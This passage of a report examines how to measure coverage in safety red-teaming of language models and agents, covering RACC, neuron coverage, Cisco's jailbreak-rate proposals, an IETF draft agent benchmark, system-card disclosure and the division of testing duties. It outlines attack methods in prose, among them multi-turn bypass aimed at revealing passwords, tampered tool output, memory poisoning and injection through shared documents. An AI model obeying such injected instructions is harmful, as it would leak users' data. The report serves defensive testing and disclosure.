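None of these percentages estimates how many failures are left. *STADS* (2018), a paper on testing conventional software, comes closer with a relative of the ecologists' formula that Bhardwaj uses for tool paths. If n observations include f₁ kinds that appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

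f₁ / n

The idea is that if many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably more that haven't appeared at all.

For example, X-AgentRed's 192 harmful scenarios followed 190 different planned paths, counting each agent separately, and 188 of those paths appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next harmful scenario would follow a new path is therefore 188/192, or 98%, so the search for new paths had barely begun. But the scenarios already included all ten of the study's categories of harm, leaving no new categories to find. Testers would probably most like to count underlying weaknesses, which several paths may share.

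The estimate is rough here because the formula assumes that the testing process stays the same, but X-AgentRed used earlier results to choose later scenarios. Like Bhardwaj's estimate, it also can't account for failures that the existing tests couldn't reach. *STADS* bounds the risk only within the testing program's search space.

### From neuron coverage to RACC

RACC belongs to an older tradition of measuring activity inside the model. A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, each of which produces a number. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above some threshold, as a counterpart to code coverage. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks, which suggested that even a large test set could leave much of a network unused. The idea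 soon drew criticism, including in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

Neuron coverage is harder to use with language models. Some versions require the normal range of every neuron over all the training data, which would take far too long to compute. Storage is also a problem. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024; not the Zhou of SIRAJ) needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal activity for just 8,000 prompts. A bigger problem is that a recipe or a line of poetry also activates neurons, so it adds to coverage without testing any safeguard. Coverage under the simplest version can also start near its maximum. In *RACC*'s experiments, the initial prompts alone activated 99% to 100% of the neurons, so later prompts could add little or nothing.

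RACC tries to measure only the internal activity that relates to harmful requests. It begins with 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, and records the model's internal state for each one in its middle layers. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions along which these states differ most. If h(x) is the internal state for a prompt x, μ is the average state over the calibration set and vⱼ is one of the directions, then

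fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

measures how strongly x activates direction j. Several of the directions have a recognisable meaning. In one model, the prompts that most activated a certain direction were about making weapons, and those for another were about harassing colleagues.

The simplest of RACC's six measures is the share of directions that at least one test activates above a threshold. If the tests activate 34 of the 64 directions above it, coverage is 53%. Two others measure how often a direction is among the strongest for a prompt and the range of strengths the tests produce. The remaining three cover combinations, such as pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together.

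RACC's developers wanted a measure that satisfies three principles. Rewording an existing test shouldn't raise coverage, adding harmless prompts shouldn't either, and adding successful jailbreaks should raise it more than adding other harmful prompts. They checked this on three open models with two sets of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. The table gives the average rise in RACC's six measures and in five versions of neuron coverage after they added the same number of prompts of each kind:

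| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron coverage, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron coverage, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Reworded prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless prompts raised neuron coverage more than jailbreaks did but hardly affected RACC. The other two principles are that rewording a prompt should add little coverage and that successful jailbreaks should add more than other harmful prompts. RACC followed these less closely. Rewording raised its coverage by 6.7% on ORBench, and successful jailbreaks added no more than other harmful prompts for one model on SorryBench.

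Zhou, Li and colleagues had rated neuron coverage more favorably, calling two versions of it "relatively effective". In their tests, adding attack prompts raised the simplest version by about 15% in some layers, compared with 3% for reworded prompts. But they started from ordinary prompts and added attacks, whereas RACC's developers started from harmful prompts and added ordinary ones. In both experiments, neuron coverage rose when a new kind of text was added, whether or not it was dangerous, so the results are more consistent than the two teams' conclusions suggest.

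### Whether RACC finds failures

A second experiment addresses undiscovered failures more directly. RACC's developers divided a pool of jailbreak attempts, 70% of which had failed, into batches and selected the batches in order of how much each would add to coverage. Halfway through, the batches selected with RACC's measures contained 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, depending on the combination of measures, compared with 89 for neuron coverage. They also spanned 37 or 38 of SorryBench's 44 categories of harm, compared with 33 for neuron coverage.

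This is the most direct evidence from the three proposals that a tester can use coverage to find failures sooner. It is also somewhat circular, because RACC is designed to give more credit to prompts that work as jailbreaks. Part of its advantage may come from predicting which attacks will succeed rather than from measuring how much of the space the tests have reached.

RACC also measures coverage only of the harms in its calibration set. In another experiment, the developers compared test suites of equal size and variety, and coverage was about 25% lower when the tests concerned categories missing from the calibration set than when they matched it. The developers reasonably present this as a sign that RACC measures the intended concepts. But it also means that tests that reach a danger nobody thought to include in the calibration set add little to coverage, and omitting them wouldn't lower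 the score.

The method needs access to the model's internal states, which in practice means its weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers tested it only on fairly small open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and on sets of single prompts, not conversations or tool use. For the office assistant, a tester would have to decide which of many model calls to measure. The directions found from short prompts might also mean something different after 100,000 tokens of documents and tool results.

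### What would validate a coverage measure

One requirement is that the coverage figure be accurate, and *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) is a good model for checking this. It studies agent skills, which are written instructions for recurring kinds of work, such as editing spreadsheets. The paper rewrites each skill as a list of rules, each with a condition and a required action. For example, an agent adding calculated values to a spreadsheet must use formulas. A test covers this rule if the agent adds calculated values at all, and a separate verdict records whether it used formulas. An agent that follows every rule can therefore have full coverage, which is impossible under Jailbreak-Zero's measure.

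Tan and colleagues found that a judge model agreed with people 88.6% of the time on whether a run had covered a rule. Runs on an existing benchmark covered only 39% to 46% of the rules. When the researchers then emphasised the instructions that agents had broken, 16.0% of the failed tasks succeeded within three attempts, although some might have passed on a retry anyway. The study tested ordinary competence, but many security requirements would fit the same form, such as "When a document contains instructions from a stranger, the agent shall not act on them."

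A coverage measure can be accurate and still fail to predict undiscovered failures. Larger suites usually have higher coverage and find more failures, so the two will rise together even if coverage has no predictive value of its own. SIRAJ's large lead in distinct tool paths, for example, nearly disappeared when suites of equal size were compared. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) controls for suite size in tests of code. It measures coverage as roughly the share of the requirements in a written programming task that the tests check. Among suites of the same size, those with higher coverage detected more faults.

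The same paper compared this measure with code coverage as a guide for a model writing extra tests. On two benchmarks, tests guided by the written requirements uncovered 31 and 28 faults that tests guided by code coverage missed, while tests guided by code coverage uncovered 4 and 5 that the others missed. This result conflicts less with the disappointing one for AI-written code than it first appears, because that study looked only at measures of the code itself.

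With code, researchers can check a coverage measure against faults that they already know about. Nobody has a complete list of an agent's failures, so the evidence has to come from people who look for them independently. A study could build many test suites of equal size and cost but different coverage, and run them all on the same agent. Another team, with its own methods and no knowledge of the suites, would then attack that agent. If F is the set of failures that the second team finds and S is the set that a suite had already found, then

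share missed = |F \ S| / |F|

Suppose the second team finds 50 failures. A suite with 40% tool coverage had already found 30 of them, missing 40%, while a suite with 14% coverage had found 20, missing 60%. Two suites could differ that much largely by chance. But if the pattern held across dozens of suites and several agents, a tester would have good reason to think coverage predicts the share of failures a suite misses.

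The second team would need to avoid using whatever the coverage measure depends on, such as X-AgentRed's graph or RACC's calibration set, since otherwise both teams might overlook the same failures. The researchers would also need a rule for deciding when two failures are the same. A sensible one, from SafeAudit, is to count two failures as one if the same fix prevents both.

None of the three proposals includes such a study, but Jung and colleagues already have the records for a rough version. They could divide X-AgentRed's scenarios into equal-sized groups with different tool coverage, then count how many of the weaknesses behind STAC's 105 harmful scenarios each group also reveals.

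## What should be tested and reported before release?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to choose tests without a validated way to measure how much they cover, then decide how much of the results to publish. Most of what outsiders learn comes from the system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, tests and known risks.

### What developers publish

Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn tests separately. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic says the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations. Either result alone would have given a different impression of the model. Anthropic also tested it on claude.ai, its chat service, where safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests in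 both kinds of test. A company that builds on the model without those instructions may therefore get worse behaviour than claude.ai users do.

One of Anthropic's cards also has separate sections on external red-teaming and on adaptive injection attacks against different surfaces (the settings in which an agent works, such as coding). It includes a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for attacks that work. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, again has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

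OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, covers prompt injection, human red-teaming and harm that emerges only from the broader context. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse isn't an attack success rate (ASR), because an answer can comply and still be useless to the attacker. OpenAI says it also made its safeguards better at using context from other conversations. This could help against attackers who split their work between separate conversations, as in the spying operation that Anthropic detected in 2025.

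Developers report prompt injection results in ways that are hard to compare. The entry for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's June 2026 card, and the entries for the older GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 come from a comparison by VentureBeat, a technology news site.

| Model | What the developer reported about prompt injection |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The best result so far on an external benchmark by Gray Swan |
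| GPT-6 Astra | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-5.2 | Benchmark scores, with no breakdown by surface or by repeated attempts |
| Gemini 3 | Improvement over earlier models, with no absolute success rates for each surface |

VentureBeat contrasts the last two with Anthropic, which it credits with publishing attack success rates for four surfaces. A reported improvement over an earlier model is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know the earlier model's rate. If attacks succeed half as often as before, the rate may have fallen from 2% to 1% or from 60% to 30%. The buyer also needs to know how many attempts the attacker had.

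Readers also need to know which version of a product the developer tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both products use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for access to Mythos. A jailbreak rate measured in those fields for one product may be quite wrong for the other.

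### Cisco's three proposals

Cisco ends its study of 15 closed models with three practices that organisations could adopt:

1. With every release, publish the multi-turn ASR for each of five attack strategies, such as role-play.
2. Before deployment, recheck the three attack procedures and three content types with the highest single-turn success rates, and consider holding the model back if any of these rates has risen by more than three points.
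3. Send a model for manual review if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction.

Measuring each strategy's success rate precisely would take larger tests than Cisco's, which had only about 93 attacks per model for each strategy. At a success rate of 25%, the margin of error for each strategy is about nine percentage points, and more if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed together. With these results, a developer could spot a strategy that works far better than the rest but couldn't rank all five.

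Cisco does explain the three-point limit. It exceeds the largest margin of error on any model's single-turn rate, which was 2.11 points. But that margin applies to all 2,006 prompts, whereas the check looks at one procedure or content type at a time. Suppose a procedure has 100 prompts and a success rate of 30%, and the tester draws new prompts for each release. The margin of error on the change between releases is

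1.96 √( 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100 ) = 12.7 points

and a model that hadn't changed at all would appear to get worse by more than three points about a third of the time. Reusing the same prompts would reduce this error, but would also give the developer a fixed set of prompts to train against.

Cisco gives less support for the 15-point limit, saying only that it flags eight of the 15 models. The smallest gap among those eight was GPT-5.2's, at 18.76 points, so a limit of 18 would have flagged the same models. A limit of 12 would have added Claude Opus 4.6. A company can use the number of models flagged to estimate its reviewers' workload, but that number is not evidence that the limit selects the right models to review.

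Because of sampling error, a test can put a model on the wrong side of the limit. For a model with rates like GPT-5.2's, the margin of error on the gap is about four points if every attack is independent and 8.5 points if only the conversations are independent. A model with a true gap of 12 points would exceed the limit by chance in 7% to 24% of tests, and one with a true gap of 18 points would fall below the limit and miss review about as often.

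More basically, the gap between a model's failure rates in the two tests doesn't measure danger. The rule flags Nova Lite, which failed less often in conversations, but it would not flag a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests. It also doesn't flag Claude Opus 4.5, whose failure rate was five times as high in conversations. A limit on the ratio of the two rates would flag Claude Opus 4.5, but it would also flag a model whose rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%.

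A large gap is still a good reason to investigate, first by checking whether the two tests used the same goals and the same judge. For release decisions, a limit on the multi-turn rate itself seems easier to defend, set according to the harm a failure could cause. A company might accept a 5% rate for insulting jokes but not for emailing the payroll file.

Cisco also asks developers to document settings that affect safety. In the blog post about its study, Cisco says it knows of no public benchmark or model card that captures a change as large as the one it saw when it turned on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast. Cisco warns in the report that most results for a single model and category rest on five attacks, but it gives less information about the judge. It takes the success labels from an existing dataset and leaves the mix of automated and human review to that dataset's methodology, so a reader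 of the report can't tell how often the labels are wrong.

### A draft benchmark for agents

Cisco's proposals concern models, and its tests left out the system prompts and filters of finished products. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), all four of whom work for the telephone company China Mobile, propose a way to test whole agents in *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*. It is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops technical standards for the internet. The draft dates from July and expires on 6 January 2027. According to its notice, it should be cited only as "work in progress". Its intended status is "informational", so it wouldn't become a standard even if the organisation eventually published a final version.

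The draft defines 55 metrics in four groups. Several address the gaps left by single-turn tests:

| Metric | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Multi-round strategic bypass | Holds a five-round conversation that gradually leads the agent towards revealing passwords or breaking safety rules |
| Tool call chain security | Alters the output of one tool and checks whether later tools carry out the altered instructions |
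| Instruction following and safety alignment | Puts safety rules at the beginning, middle or end of a very long text and checks whether the model forgets them |
| Goal drift control | Sets fixed rules, then runs a long task in several stages |
| Memory poisoning defence | Plants an instruction in the agent's memory in one session and tries to trigger it in the next |

These tests cover more of a system than most of the benchmarks discussed so far, but their descriptions omit many details. "Extremely long" text could mean 30,000 tokens or 900,000, and the five-round test could use a fixed script or an adaptive attacker.

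Each metric is the share of test cases that the agent passes. A case without a timely response counts as a failure, so a slow agent can look insecure. The evaluator averages the metrics within each group, then averages the four groups to get a score out of 100. The five-round conversation is one of 14 metrics in its group. With equal weights, an agent that failed every such conversation and passed everything else would score

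100 − 100 / (4 × 14) = 98.2

The draft partly guards against this. Its "low risk" rating requires at least 80 points and no medium- or high-risk security defects, so an evaluator who considered the failure serious could withhold the rating, although the score alone would not reveal the failure.

Evaluators may also change the weights to suit the agent and its use. An agent with group scores of 95, 60, 90 and 90 gets 83.75 overall with equal weights. If the second group counts for 40% and the others for 20% each, it gets 79, which is in the medium-risk range. Han and colleagues want the scores to allow comparisons between agents, which would require evaluators to publish their weights and preferably all 55 results.

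The draft is stricter about what an evaluation must include. Han and colleagues consider an evaluation incomplete unless it covers the agent's inputs, decisions, actions and memory. This sets a minimum standard, but a very coarse one, since a single test of each part would seem to meet it.

### Laws and official guidance

Official documents are less specific. According to Cisco, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and its supplement on generative AI call for adversarial testing, and Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires tests of robustness and cybersecurity. Cisco found that, as of May 2026, none of them specified the form of interaction to test, such as single prompts or conversations. Cisco also mentions a forthcoming NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity.

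Article 15 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, so an ordinary office assistant would usually fall outside it. Its requirements also don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

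Two American states have laws aimed at the largest developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes similar duties under both, mainly to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A framework is the company's own account of how it handles risk. In it, the company could commit to multi-turn tests at a stated context length, or only to "rigorous red-teaming", which would give a reader very little information about the tests.

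### Dividing the work

Even a thorough system card can't show how a particular office assistant will behave, because the developer doesn't know which files and tools the assistant will have. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It calls agent security a shared responsibility and says the guidance for each party should match the parts of the system it controls. The last column below applies this to the office assistant.

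| Party | Duties in the brief | What it is well placed to test |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anticipate likely uses, assess general risks, defend against prompt injection and memory poisoning | The model in long conversations, with common tools and very long inputs |
| Deployer | Isolate the agent, limit its access, check inputs and outputs, monitor it and keep logs where appropriate | Whether this assistant, with these files and this email tool, can leak the payroll file |
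| Tool provider | Supply tools that others can integrate | Whether a stranger can put text into the tool's results |
| User | Choose what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant | Very little |

The brief also gives a role to websites and merchants, which may be able to detect what the agents they deal with are authorized to do.

The deployer's part matters because the damage from a successful injection depends on how the agent is set up. The effect may be small in a tightly isolated agent with few tools, while an agent with broad access to files and passwords might leak data. The Forum repeats a rule of thumb that an agent becomes especially dangerous when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The office assistant meets all three conditions. One proposed remedy is never to allow all three at once, for example by letting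 the assistant email only approved addresses. A deployer can check such a restriction with ordinary software tests, which is much easier than estimating how often injections will succeed against a model. The Forum acknowledges that these restrictions can make an agent less useful.

The deployers' duties listed are mostly controls and don't include attacking the finished system before release. The Forum does say that many agent security issues lack standard benchmarks or methods for adversarial testing, and it calls for tests of reliability on sensitive tasks with no attacker involved. But someone has to test the model, tools and data together. The deployer is the obvious candidate because only it has access to all three, though a small company may not have the skills. As a group of developers, the Forum also has an interest in giving others a large share of the responsibility.

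Developers could help deployers by publishing enough detail to repeat their tests. A company that knew the attack budget, judge and system prompt used to measure a published injection rate could run the same test with its own tools and see how much the rate changed. Cisco suggests that buyers either require developers to disclose both single-turn and multi-turn rates or commission independent multi-turn tests before they approve a model.

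### Objections to fuller disclosure

Cost is a weaker objection to automated tests than one might expect. To bring the margin of error for each of Cisco's five strategies down to three points, a developer would need about 800 independent attacks per strategy, or 4,000 in all. Suppose each attack is a ten-turn conversation with 23,500 tokens of input, as in the earlier example, and 4,000 of output. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices the model under test would cost

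4,000 × (23,500 × $8 + 4,000 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $1,392

The attacker and the judge would add to this cost, but probably not enough to trouble a company that trains such models. Testing long contexts is more expensive. Looking for a 1% failure rate in a nearly full context window would take three billion input tokens, which at the same price would cost $24,000 for a single version of the test. A leading developer can afford that too, but many deployers can't, which is a reason for the developer to run the test once and publish the result.

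Li and colleagues favour human testers but accept that they cost far more than automated attackers. Developers could reasonably use human testers for major releases and automated attackers for smaller updates, provided they report which they used.

Training to the test is a more serious worry. Hu and colleagues raise it as an objection to fixed lists of harmful requests, and MLCommons keeps half of AILuminate's prompts secret to guard against it. Cisco's second proposal is particularly vulnerable. The most successful procedure in its single-turn test worked 37.50% of the time, over 14 points more than the tenth-ranked one, and Cisco notes that blocking it could noticeably lower a model's overall attack success rate. If the developer made the model recognise that one procedure and little else, the overall rate would improve much more than security did. Cisco itself warns against improving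 the headline figure while missing the failures that matter. Using new prompts for each release or an adaptive attacker would help, but both make it harder to compare releases. Secret prompts also require outsiders to trust whoever holds them.

Published tests can also help attackers. Han and colleagues warn that people could use test material to attack systems in use, or exploit a flaw before it is fixed, and their draft forbids test cases that contain directly exploitable attacks. Bazinska and colleagues also left their strongest attacks out of the public dataset. These are good reasons to withhold working prompts, but much weaker reasons to withhold success rates. An attacker who reads that role-play works best against a certain model saves only a little time, because trying all five of Cisco's strategies would take an afternoon.

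The risk is greater when a deployer publishes its own results. If they show that a company's assistant obeys instructions in shared documents, attackers learn of a specific target and a weakness they might never have found without access to the assistant. The deployer would do better to fix the problem first, and to share the details only with the tool's provider and the model's developer.
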